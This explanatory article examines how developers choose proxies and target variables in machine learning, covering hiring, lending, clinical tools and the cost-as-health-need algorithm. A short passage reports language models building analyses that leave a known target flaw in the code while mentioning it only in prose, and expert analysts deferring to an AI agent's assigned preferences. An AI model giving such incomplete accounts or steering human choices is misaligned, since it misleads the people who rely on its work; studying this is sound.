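# Proxy choice in machine learning: who decides what data, labels and goals stand for

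## What a proxy is and where machine learning needs one

In machine learning, a proxy is something measurable that stands in for something a developer cares about but cannot measure directly. Learning programs need proxies because they work on records, such as numbers, text and images, while people state their aims in ordinary words, like "hire good staff" or "drive safely". Somebody has to decide which record will stand for a good employee or safe driving, and the finished system follows that decision.

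An employer wants to hire good salespeople. The company's files don't record how good each salesperson is, but they do record how much each one sold. So a developer builds a model, a program that turns an applicant's details into a prediction, and has it predict sales revenue. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) mentions the highest expected revenue as an objective an employer might give a hiring program. Revenue is a reasonable choice, but it favours people who inherit the richest accounts and leaves out the time a salesperson spends training colleagues.

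Researchers who study measurement call what the employer cares about, being a good salesperson, a *construct*. Revenue is the *proxy* for it. The rule that connects the two ("add up each person's sales over twelve months and call the top third good") is the *operationalization*. That rule produces the *target variable*, which the developer trains the model to predict. Each past employee's value for that variable is a *label*, and the model's inputs, such as schooling and previous jobs, are *features*. Developers call the labels *ground truth* because they treat them as correct when training and testing a model, but labels that match the sales records may still be wrong about who is a good salesperson.

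This vocabulary comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence and ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) proposed it as a framework for computing. One of the paper's simpler examples is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. A developer can set status equal to income, assume a curved relation between the two, or include wealth, education and occupation. Each choice involves assumptions that someone should state and test. Measuring income also requires a rule. The paper cites a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, whose software added up the wages that arrived within a rolling month. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive less benefit as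 a result.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives other ordinary examples, with graduation as a proxy for "academic success" and hospital readmission as a proxy for "quality of care". It calls an imperfect fit between a proxy and the construct it stands for a "proxy-construct mismatch".

A published sales study has all these parts. In *Salespeople Performance Evaluation with Predictive Analytics in B2B*, Calixto and Ferreira (2020) used records on 594 salespeople at a global freight forwarder, a company that arranges the shipping of other companies' goods. The firm had sorted 695 yearly records into Not Performing (373), Good (269) and Outstanding (53), in a column headed "Talent". To count as Good, a person had to increase sales on at least two products, show growth in at least seven months of the year, have some sales opportunities on record and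 reach "a good target achievement". The model matched the firm's classes with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

The model reproduces the column well, but it is less clear whether the column measures talent. Managers set the sales targets unevenly. In the paper's illustration, Portugal's whole quota goes to two people in Lisbon and none to Oporto. Calixto and Ferreira concede that a salesperson does not always get a reasonable target, and their data do not record seniority, although the firm's guidelines tie targets to it. The printed formula for target achievement divides the target by the growth, so selling more would lower the score. This is probably a misprint, but a reader cannot tell from the accuracy figure. Calixto and Ferreira state twice that they did not aim to assess how the firm measures performance.

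### Scoring the model and judging the proxy

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) give notation for the gap between a construct and the data column that stands for it. Y* is the construct, which the data do not contain (in their example, whether a patient has long COVID). U is the set of outcomes that the data do contain, such as diagnosis codes and survey answers. A function g combines these into the proxy, Y = g(U). X is the set of features, and developers train the model f so that f(X) comes as close as possible to Y.

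At the freight firm, Y* is talent, U is the growth and target figures, g is the firm's sorting rules, and Y is the three classes. The features in X were largely the same sales figures as U, so f mostly had to reproduce g. A hiring model has a harder task because X includes nothing later than the application form, while Y isn't available until a year or more afterward.

To score f, a developer sets aside some records before training, runs the model on them and counts the matches:

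accuracy of f = (records where f(X) = Y) ÷ (all records set aside)

Both quantities are in the computer, so anyone with the data can do this sum. The matching score for g would be

accuracy of g = (records where g(U) = Y*) ÷ (all records)

and there is no column for Y*. If there were, nobody would need g. Guo and colleagues draw the consequence that data can neither train g nor evaluate it.

So f can score well even when g is worthless. Suppose the employer's rule calls every past employee good. A model that answers "good" to every application then has perfect accuracy but is useless. Milder versions of this failure are harder to spot. Guo and colleagues judge a proxy on both performance, meaning how accurately a model can predict it, and relevance, meaning how faithfully it represents the construct. Software can measure performance, but judging relevance takes people who know the field.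 A more relevant proxy may also be harder to predict. Doctors would most like a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, twelve hours ahead, but the signs are sparse at that point and a model may do badly. A three-hour warning is further from what they wanted but may be more useful on the ward.

Asking managers who their best people are can help measure Y*, but a manager's rating is also an observed outcome and so belongs in U. It may not agree with the sales figures either. Calixto and Ferreira cite a meta-analysis that found only a low correlation between objective and subjective measures of sales success. Researchers can compare several imperfect measures to build a case for *construct validity*, which is how well a measurement captures the intended construct. That case may be strong or weak, but it can't be reduced to a percentage of the same kind as 92.5.

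In her lecture slides *Sustainable Software*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2023) makes a similar distinction. She calls accuracy and related metrics an internal test, and she wants tests against real-world goals as well. She warns that real-world data cannot replace those goals, because the data are also a proxy.

### What counts as a cup

Hildebrandt argues that qualification precedes quantification, because someone has to decide what qualifies as an item before anyone can count the items. Her example is a count of all the cups in a building. Whether to include a small glass used for espresso, or a cup that only ever holds soup, depends on what the number is for. The researcher who writes the definition will probably send assistants to do the counting, and they may include items that nobody meant to count. The total can be useless for its purpose even if the arithmetic is correct.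 Deciding what qualifies is far more hazardous for concepts that an insurer wants to use in calculations, such as "damage", "duty of care" or "fraudulent behaviour".

She takes the point from the sociologists Callon and Law (2003), in *On Qualculation, Agency and Otherness*. They borrow the word "qualculation" from a colleague, Cochoy, to cover judgement as well as arithmetic. On their account, people reach a court's verdict and a spreadsheet total in the same way. They take items out of their surroundings, lay them side by side, relate them to one another and extract a result. Callon and Law write, "Things have to qualify before they can enter a process of qualculation." They add that the items change shape in the process to fit the frame.

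Hildebrandt's use of this is narrower and easier to defend, because it requires only that we define a thing before we count it. Even height, which anyone can measure with a tape, needs a definition. Jacobs and Wallach point out that someone must first decide whether to include hair and shoes, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair.

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes the same step. It separates the broad "background concept" from the "systematized concept", the explicit definition that evaluators settle on before they build a measuring instrument. This helps distinguish disagreements about a definition from disagreements about how to measure it. Two employers may agree that a good salesperson keeps customers but disagree about how to measure that, or one may want loyal customers and the other quick sales. Jacobs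 and Wallach treat disagreements about what a construct means as debates about values, and they object when developers conduct them in mathematical terms that the people most affected have trouble following.

### Where the choice falls in each kind of learning

Machine learning has three main kinds. In *Assumptions of Making Things Computable*, Hildebrandt (2021) locates the choice of proxy in the labelling for supervised learning, in the training data for unsupervised learning, and in the goal for reinforcement learning.

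Supervised learning uses labeled examples, as in the hiring case. A developer collects past cases, picks the outcome to predict, decides which features to offer, runs a procedure to find the best predictor, and checks the result on records kept out of training. Kleinberg and colleagues stress how much depends on the choice of cases and outcome. After the developer has made those choices and selected the features, the statistics largely determine which features count and for how much. Their example is police recruitment. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents, and a developer who picks arrests as the outcome will fill the department with officers who are good at making arrests.

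People still choose proxies in unsupervised learning, though the choice can be easy to miss because there are no labels. The program looks for structure in the data, often by grouping similar records. Calixto and Ferreira describe a system, by a researcher named Jing, that grouped employees by their ratings on qualities such as innovation, learning and efficiency. The groups are named Best, Better, General and Worse. A grouping procedure can put similar ratings together, but a person has to name a group "Best", and someone had already decided that a handful of ratings would stand for an employee.

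In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The method rests on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number. Hildebrandt objects that this makes the goal and its proxy change places. For example, a program that decides which customer to phone next might earn one point per sale. The point stands for everything the employer hoped to gain by phoning customers, but a sale that the customer later regrets earns the same point as any other.

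The map is a useful first guide, mainly because it counters the idea that the machine chooses its own proxies in unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Its details are less precise. In the 2023 slides, Hildebrandt replaces the goal with "prompts in reinforcement learning with human feedback", the method developers use to tune chatbots on people's judgements. This is narrower than the goal and also less exact, because a prompt is only the text to which the chatbot responds. The reward usually comes from a preference model, which developers train on people's comparisons of outputs. Her example for unsupervised learning is a collection of case law used to predict court decisions, but such prediction normally needs the outcome of each case as a label, which makes it at least partly supervised.

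The three places also overlap. A supervised model depends on its training data as much as on its labels, and a feature can itself be a proxy, as when income stands for social status. The 2021 version is more defensible, as long as readers don't treat it as a complete list.

### The other meaning of "proxy"

In discrimination law, "proxy" has a different meaning. A lender who may not consider race can still consider postcodes, and in a segregated city a postcode carries much of the same information. Lawyers then call the postcode a proxy for race. In the notation above, this kind of proxy is a feature in X that stands for a protected attribute the developer left out of X, whereas a proxy in the measurement sense is Y, which stands for Y*. Tschantz (2022) surveys the legal sense in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and briefly mentions the measurement sense, using the example of a parole board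 that wants to know who will reoffend but has records only of who was convicted again. Tschantz grants that one could call this "proxying" but treats it as a separate matter.

Unlike Y, which a developer picks on purpose, a postcode can stand in for race without anyone choosing it to. *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) explains that a program with no information about race will find features that predict the outcome partly because they correlate with race, and would find others if the law forbade those. Scholars and courts disagree about what makes such a feature a proxy. Some point to the correlation, some to a history of injustice behind it, and some to the intention of whoever uses the feature.

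One system can have both problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) listed them separately for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law. They called one "defining the problem", which includes deciding what a good employee is, and the other "proxies". They described Evolv, a company that built software to predict how soon staff would quit. Distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but it can also track race because American neighbourhoods are segregated, so Evolv removed it from the model. Removing it did not change the target or settle whether an employee who stays is a good one.

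## How developers choose a target variable

People outside a company see a model only after its target variable has been chosen, and few records remain of the meetings where people argued about the choice. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe one such argument in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and collected more than fifty interviews and 400 pages of notes.

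### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

The argument took place at CarCorp, a subsidiary of DataVector whose name is also a pseudonym. CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or very little credit history. Car dealers pay for these details, called leads. A project manager wanted to use machine learning to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

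Nobody had defined lead quality. Some colleagues thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and the team then narrowed quality down to "financeability", meaning how likely the person was to get a loan. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so the team planned to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve one, which made the dealer's decision the target variable.

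CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but it had far less data on which ones dealers had approved, and even less on why. Few dealers reported back because they gained little from doing so. The data scientists said matching was impossible with so little data and told the business team to start collecting more. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data the company already had.

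Credit scores were an obvious candidate, since dealers check them before lending. CarCorp couldn't look up exact scores because US law requires the person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that makes no loans. It had a rough range, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of its leads, supplied partly by applicants and partly by outside agencies. Adding this range as a feature had helped the company predict who could get a loan, so the business team asked whether the range could itself be the target variable, with machine learning predicting it for everyone else.

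The ranges overlapped, because one supplier might use 451 to 500 and another 476 to 525. Business analysts then pointed out that, according to market research and industry talk, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The model now only had to separate people above 500 from those below. But many records were marked 476 to 525 and could fall on either side. The data scientist's best attempts to separate them did only slightly better than chance. He tried free tax statistics for each postcode area, which didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but he couldn't tell whether it would help until the company had paid for it, and the company decided not to buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

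Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. A credit score above 500 stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for financeability, which stood for quality. Each step was sensible given the one before, but most of them lost something. Using financeability left out whether the dealer stocked the right car, and using credit scores left out the differences between dealers, which were the reason for matching. It is hard to say who decided that a score above 500 meant a good lead, because no one person did. By the end, a business analyst no longer mentioned the quality of leads. He blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one sort of bad credit from another, since people have thousands of reasons for it.

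The company stopped because it could not predict the target. If the model had been more accurate, the company might well have used it with the same target, and it would have treated people differently from the original plan. Matching gives most applicants a chance with some dealer, though it repeats whatever prejudices dealers showed in the past. A cut-off at 500 hides everyone below it from dealers, including people whom some dealers would have financed, but it might introduce dealers to customers they had been ignoring. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is plainly fairer. They report that the staff did not openly discuss the ethics of the choice.

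### Making do with the data at hand

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) suggests that CarCorp's difficulties are common. It draws on interviews in late 2023 with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then talked through an invented one, such as predicting which students are "academically at-risk".

In traditional measurement, a researcher who wants to measure proficiency in maths defines it, designs a test, and then collects scores. The data scientists instead started with data that somebody had collected for another purpose, and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is available.

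The data scientists weighed five criteria. *Validity* and *predictive performance* correspond to the relevance and performance criteria that Guo and colleagues use to judge a proxy. *Simplicity* matters because colleagues have to understand and maintain the model, *portability* because another school or hospital may not record the same data, and *resource requirements* because better data take time and money. The data scientists were stricter about some criteria than others. One would go ahead only if the model reached 0.7 on a common performance measure where guessing scores 0.5. Validity had no such cut-off, and they often accepted less of it when that made the model simpler or cheaper. Guerdan and colleagues suspect this is because performance is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

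When a target fell short on some criterion, the data scientists had five ways of changing it.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Takes over a target that others have used for a similar job | Predicting whether an applicant's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one | Scoring "academic work ethic" from grades and test results together |
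| Swapping | Drops one outcome for another | Moving from heart disease to kidney function as the measure of diabetes complications |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap, plentiful measure and checks it against a scarce, better one | Judging reading ability from an early lesson on a learning platform, with a check against the few test scores available |
| Refining | Adjusts the rules that define the outcome | Rewriting the definitions of pets' diseases with vets, 20 to 30 times |

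CarCorp swapped one target variable for another when it moved from dealer decisions to credit scores. A data scientist's swap from heart disease to kidney function shows why this strategy needs scrutiny. The data scientist found heart disease hard to predict, while kidney function was much more closely tied to the blood markers already in the data. But some of those markers were also close to the definition of the kidney outcome, so it was unclear how much the model was really predicting. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

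The work-ethic score is more inventive but also more doubtful. Its developer predicted each student's grades from their test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. Some evidence supported this. In a class the developer taught, students with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores correlated with staying enrolled and graduating. But an illness or an evening job can also lower a student's grades relative to their test scores and cause them to drop out, so graduation figures can't distinguish these students from lazy ones.

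Borrowing a metric from the field can also cause problems. A developer of essay-scoring software adopted the field's most prominent accuracy metric, and the resulting model almost never gave an essay the top mark of six. Some students rewrote their essays as many as sixty times trying to get a six. Nobody had foreseen this from the literature, and the developer changed the metric after seeing it.

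Only one of the fifteen described abandoning a project over a flaw in its formulation. This data scientist had a model that predicted coeliac test results with good accuracy, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everybody. This mismatch did not show in the accuracy figure, so it was less visible than the problem that ended CarCorp's project. The data scientist noticed it by asking how patients had come to be in the data, and gave up the project when no workaround seemed good enough.

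Guerdan and colleagues found the participants through their professional networks, and the participants described their own work. Many of the cleverest examples come from people with long experience. Beginners would probably know fewer of these strategies and check the results less carefully.

### Carrying on with a target known to be wrong

Some developers see that their target variable is flawed and finish the model anyway. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead* (2025), looked for cases in medicine. Their search found ten papers from January 2023 to June 2024 whose developers had built tools to support clinical decisions using the text of patient records. For each paper, they worked out the ideal target variable from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the one the developers had used. In three of the ten, the developers' target variable fell short of the ideal.

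One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to a hospital's written criteria for urgency. Its developers trained it on past decisions, including some that had not followed the criteria, because too few had followed them and relabelling the rest by hand would have taken too long. Another tool was meant to catch depression in cancer patients, which doctors often miss. Its labels came from recorded diagnoses, so patients whose depression had been missed were labelled as not depressed. The developers tried several other proxies and found none good enough. A third tool was meant to choose the best treatment for low back pain, but the data showed only which treatment patients had been referred to, with no follow-up on whether it worked.

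All three teams acknowledged the problem in their papers and described the data that would solve it, but they either judged those data too costly or didn't have them. Kernahan and colleagues argue that the teams carried on because they had other goals that the available data could serve. An automatic sorter saves staff time even if it sorts no better than the staff did. The back-pain team wanted to know whether adding a source of data improved prediction, which they could test with almost any target as long as it stayed the same throughout. Academics also need to publish, and a new application counts as a contribution even if it doesn't help patients.

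Research of this kind is legitimate, and Kernahan and colleagues say other researchers need to hear about failed attempts. Their complaint is about the abstracts, which are all that many readers see. The back-pain abstract describes models as "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", although this one had learned only which treatments doctors chose. The depression abstract describes a model that identifies patients at risk, but doesn't mention that it learned only from diagnosed cases. The referral abstract describes sorting "based on clinical prioritization criteria". Kernahan and colleagues class the last two as accurate but missing crucial context, though that seems too lenient for the referral paper.

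They also warn against settling for a target that only makes existing decisions faster. A hospital that automates its old referral decisions may find them harder to improve. A flaw left out of the summary can reappear once a tool is in use, as happened with an American algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for health need.

Finding this in three papers out of ten is weak evidence of how common it is, and Kernahan and colleagues make no estimate. They lacked full access to the data and could spot a mismatch only from what the developers disclosed, so some of the other seven papers may have similar, undisclosed faults.

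### Drifting towards what is easy to predict

A developer with many outcomes to choose from can also end up with a poor target by picking the one with the best performance figures. Those figures can depend heavily on how the developer defines the target. In an early version of their study, Guo and colleagues cite a comparison of four definitions of the sepsis task, in which the balance of cases in the data ranged from 1:15 under one definition to 1:750 under another.

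For the final version, Guo and colleagues recruited 48 science and technology students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems, to offer them therapy, and the other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped, to offer them tutoring. For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no survey answers to build a target from. The mental health answers ranged from "Frequently feel worried about mental health" to "Frequently washing hands". A target could be one answer or two joined by "or", which gave 55 candidates (10 single answers and 45 pairs). For any candidate, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of the target cases that the model finds.

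Participants worked with two of four interfaces, so 24 people used each one:

- Baseline gave no recommendations. Participants built candidates by hand and saw how well the model did.
- Relevance First ranked the candidates by a relevance score. A language model produced the score by comparing the wording of the candidate with the wording of the goal.
- Performance First ranked them by sensitivity.
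- Pareto Front showed both scores and put at the top the candidates that no other candidate beat on both.

The interface changed what people chose. In every row of the table, people using the interface named first chose less relevant targets with more sensitive models. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

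| Interfaces compared | Relevance, scored by the language model | Relevance, from participants' own judgements | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance First and Pareto Front | 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Performance First and Relevance First | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Baseline and Pareto Front | 1.16 | 0.75 (p = 0.066) | 0.84 |
| Baseline and Relevance First | 1.14 | not reported | not reported |

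Guo and colleagues also tracked which candidates participants looked at as they worked. With the Baseline interface, participants began with highly relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones that were easier to predict, without any recommendation to do so. Those using Relevance First moved the same way but stopped sooner, perhaps because they could see the relevance score falling. Those using Performance First moved towards more relevant candidates but stayed close to the high performance scores they had started with. Guo and colleagues call the influence of the performance scores "performance bias".

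"Bias" may be too strong a word. Participants were given no rule for weighing relevance against sensitivity, because there is no standard answer, so a person who gave up some relevance to find more of the struggling students may have made a reasonable tradeoff. The interface's effect on that tradeoff is harder to defend. Eighteen participants said that the system's rankings or recommendation levels had biased their selections, and some noticed that they had weighed relevance and sensitivity differently with different interfaces. Yet whichever interface they had used, participants rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average and were about equally satisfied with it. One participant described seeing that some candidates had higher sensitivity, then reconsidering them and finding reasons why they might be relevant.

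The study's participants were students, and a doctor or school administrator may have a firmer idea of what the target should be. The relevance score measures similarity of wording, so it can miss causes and context. Two of the four interfaces also displayed the score, so in half the sessions participants saw the measure that the researchers later used to judge their choices. The column based on participants' own judgements avoids most of this problem. It shows smaller effects, and the effect for Baseline falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

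Guo and colleagues also designed the task so that relevance conflicted with performance. They chose survey answers so that the relevant ones were hard to predict, and for the academic task they gave the mental health data new names to get the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when relevance and performance conflict, but not how often that happens. Guo and colleagues suggest that quick feedback encourages the drift, which is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test this because every participant had quick feedback.

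### The case for improvising

Guerdan and colleagues don't want data scientists to give up bricolage. Collecting better data may burden other people. The developer who judged reading and maths on a learning platform would not have asked for more tests even if schools had allowed it, because testing takes time away from lessons. Working with real cases also exposes problems that developers would miss when planning, such as the essay scorer that never gave a six. Scarce data can also lead to good ideas. The learning platform developer said that with unlimited data the team would have collected test results for everybody and never tried using an early lesson to judge reading.

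Guerdan and colleagues oppose a rule, proposed by some researchers, that developers fix the target before training any model. They compare it to blindfolding the person doing the work. But they also found "standard erosion", where a team relaxes its standard of validity a little with each revision. To prevent this, they propose that teams set a minimum for every criterion before starting. Kernahan and colleagues similarly recommend that developers define success beforehand and say what would make them stop.

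The defence is strongest where the developer has something better to check the proxy against, even for a few cases. The reading measure passed a comparison with real test scores, and vets read the clinical notes to find animals that the disease definitions had misclassified. The back-pain team had no such check. Referral records can't show which treatment worked without follow-up, so somebody has to collect the missing outcomes. Kernahan and colleagues are right to ask for that investment in such cases, though Guerdan and colleagues are right that most projects won't get it.

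How much imperfection a developer accepts also depends on what the model is for. The reading developer accepted a rough measure because the team used it to assess changes to the platform, but would have wanted a stricter one for university admissions. That is reasonable, but it means the developer judges how much is at stake for other people.

### Targets chosen with automated tools

Software has started to help developers choose a target. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 system that tries every potential target in a dataset and shows the user how well a model can predict each one. Given their results, showing people these scores without some measure of relevance is risky. Language models can now write the whole analysis from a request in ordinary English.

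Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave such requests to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in child welfare, healthcare and employment. They tested for one mistake, which they call ignoring "decision dependency". For example, a child welfare agency deciding whether to investigate a report about a family needs to know how likely the child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing. But its records include both children it left alone and children it helped, and the help may have prevented some of the harm.

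Suppose the agency has records of 100 similar children. It investigated 50, and 5 of them were later the subject of another report. It left the other 50 alone, and 20 of them were. A model trained on all the records learns a risk of 25 in 100. The risk without help is 20 in 50, or 40 per cent, so the model makes these children look safer than they are. In symbols, let T be 1 if the agency stepped in and 0 if it did not, and let Y(0) be what would happen without intervention. The agency wants the average of Y(0) for children with features X, and the model has learned the average of the recorded Y. Training only on the children left alone fixes this:

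E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The equation holds if, among children with the same features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how the child would have fared without help. It fails if caseworkers acted on something they saw in the home but did not record. The equation also requires that some children with each relevant combination of features were not investigated.

Without a hint in the request, the six models that Zhang and Coston tested in August 2026 never handled the problem in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models, tested after their release in September, handled it in 23 per cent of child welfare responses, 2 per cent of healthcare responses and 78 per cent of employment responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99 or 100 per cent. For the newer models, describing the intervention and how the agency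 would use the predictions was nearly always enough.

In 57 per cent of their unprompted child welfare responses, the newer models described the problem but left it in the code. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explained that the predictions of the model it had built reflected past screening practice and did not give the risk without services. A careful reader of the response would learn this, but someone who only ran the code would not.

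This evidence about proxies is indirect. Zhang and Coston chose decision dependency partly because it has a concrete fix, at least under suitable conditions. No such formula can determine whether hospital costs are a good measure of illness, and they leave proxy outcomes to further research. Still, the evidence suggests that a language model given a table of data and a vague request will tend to predict the column as it stands.

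Fixing the target in advance doesn't remove the AI tool's influence either. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 automated analyses with models that are now a generation or more old. They specified the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but the models still differed in which variables they included and how they ran the statistics, and often reached opposite conclusions. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible and one that openly encouraged the models to hunt for support.

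Human reviewers are the usual safeguard, but they may go along with the tool. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Anthropic in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent was instructed to favour. Across all the choices in the study, including which population to examine and how to weight the data, the analysts followed the agent 86 per cent of the time. Some would presumably have made the same choices anyway, but the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences at random, so its advice carried no information about which measure was better.

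## How the choice of target changes who is selected

Suppose a clinic can offer extra nursing care to 500 of its 2,000 patients. The patients fall into two groups of 1,000, and each group has 100 people at every level of need from 1 to 10. The clinic has no measure of need, so it uses the cost of a year's care as a proxy. In group A, that cost equals a person's level of need. People in group B live further away and see a doctor less often, so their care costs 0.7 times their level of need. The clinic enrols everyone with a predicted cost of 7 or more.

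If k is a group's cost per unit of need, the lowest need that qualifies is 7 ÷ k, which is 7 in group A and 10 in group B. A patient in group A with a need of 7 gets a nurse, but a patient in group B with a need of 9 does not, because their care costs only 6.3. The clinic enrols 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. If it had ranked patients by need and split the last places evenly, it would have enrolled 250 from each.

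The usual checks would not reveal this. A model given last year's bills might predict cost almost perfectly, even without information about groups. If its predictions were perfect, its accuracy would be 100 per cent in both groups, and patients with a predicted cost of 7 would cost 7 in either group. Cost and need also have a correlation of 0.93 across all 2,000 patients. The fault appears only when someone compares the needs of patients from the two groups who have the same score.

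This is *label bias*, a gap between proxy and construct that differs between groups. If care cost 0.7 times need for everybody, the clinic could enrol the right people by lowering its cut-off, because ranking patients by cost would give the same order as ranking them by need. Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem when the ratio of cost to need differs between groups, because at a cut-off of 3.5, group A would qualify at a need of 3.5 and group B at a need of 5.

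### Health costs as a proxy for health need

The best-known real case has the same structure. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

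The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was at or above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

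At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. But the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

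The algorithm selected fewer Black patients than their health warranted. They made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold and only 11.9 per cent of the sample, but they were also sicker on average. Someone who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

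| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models are fairly close on the first three measures. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

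The paper's abstract gives a larger figure for the effect of a remedy, a rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which no real model would have when making its predictions. The 26.7 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

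The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts only conditions that doctors have diagnosed. People who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed illness, in which case the count would understate the gap. Laboratory results and vital signs support the main finding, since Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score.

Cost was a defensible target because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, but would have made up 29.2 per cent if the same number of patients had been chosen by predicted chronic conditions.

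The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost target with an index of predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some improvement was likely, since the new target included health and the test measured health. But they kept the same features and training method, so the change of target accounts for the result.

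These figures describe one system as it ran more than a decade ago. In 2019 the researchers were working with the manufacturer on a better version. They also offered other developers free help, according to *Research Insights*, a digest from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Stoyanovich and Wood have since reprinted the paper for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a measure called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets using only 1,024 patient records. That would help a hospital with little data, provided it has recorded a better target to compare with cost.

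Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released an artificial dataset with similar statistical patterns. Other researchers, including two of the groups discussed below, have used it to test their own ideas about targets. Their results are useful but don't show that the same thing happens at other hospitals.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

American judges often decide whether to hold someone before trial partly on a statistical estimate of the danger to the public. The estimate is meant to predict future crime, but the records contain only arrests and convictions. Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two examples. In Seattle, concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for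 white people doing the same. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police ticketed the same amount of speeding differently across neighbourhoods.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the usual advice to include every available feature, such as the neighbourhood, can fail when the label is biased. The reason usually given for the advice is that a model can give a useless feature no weight.

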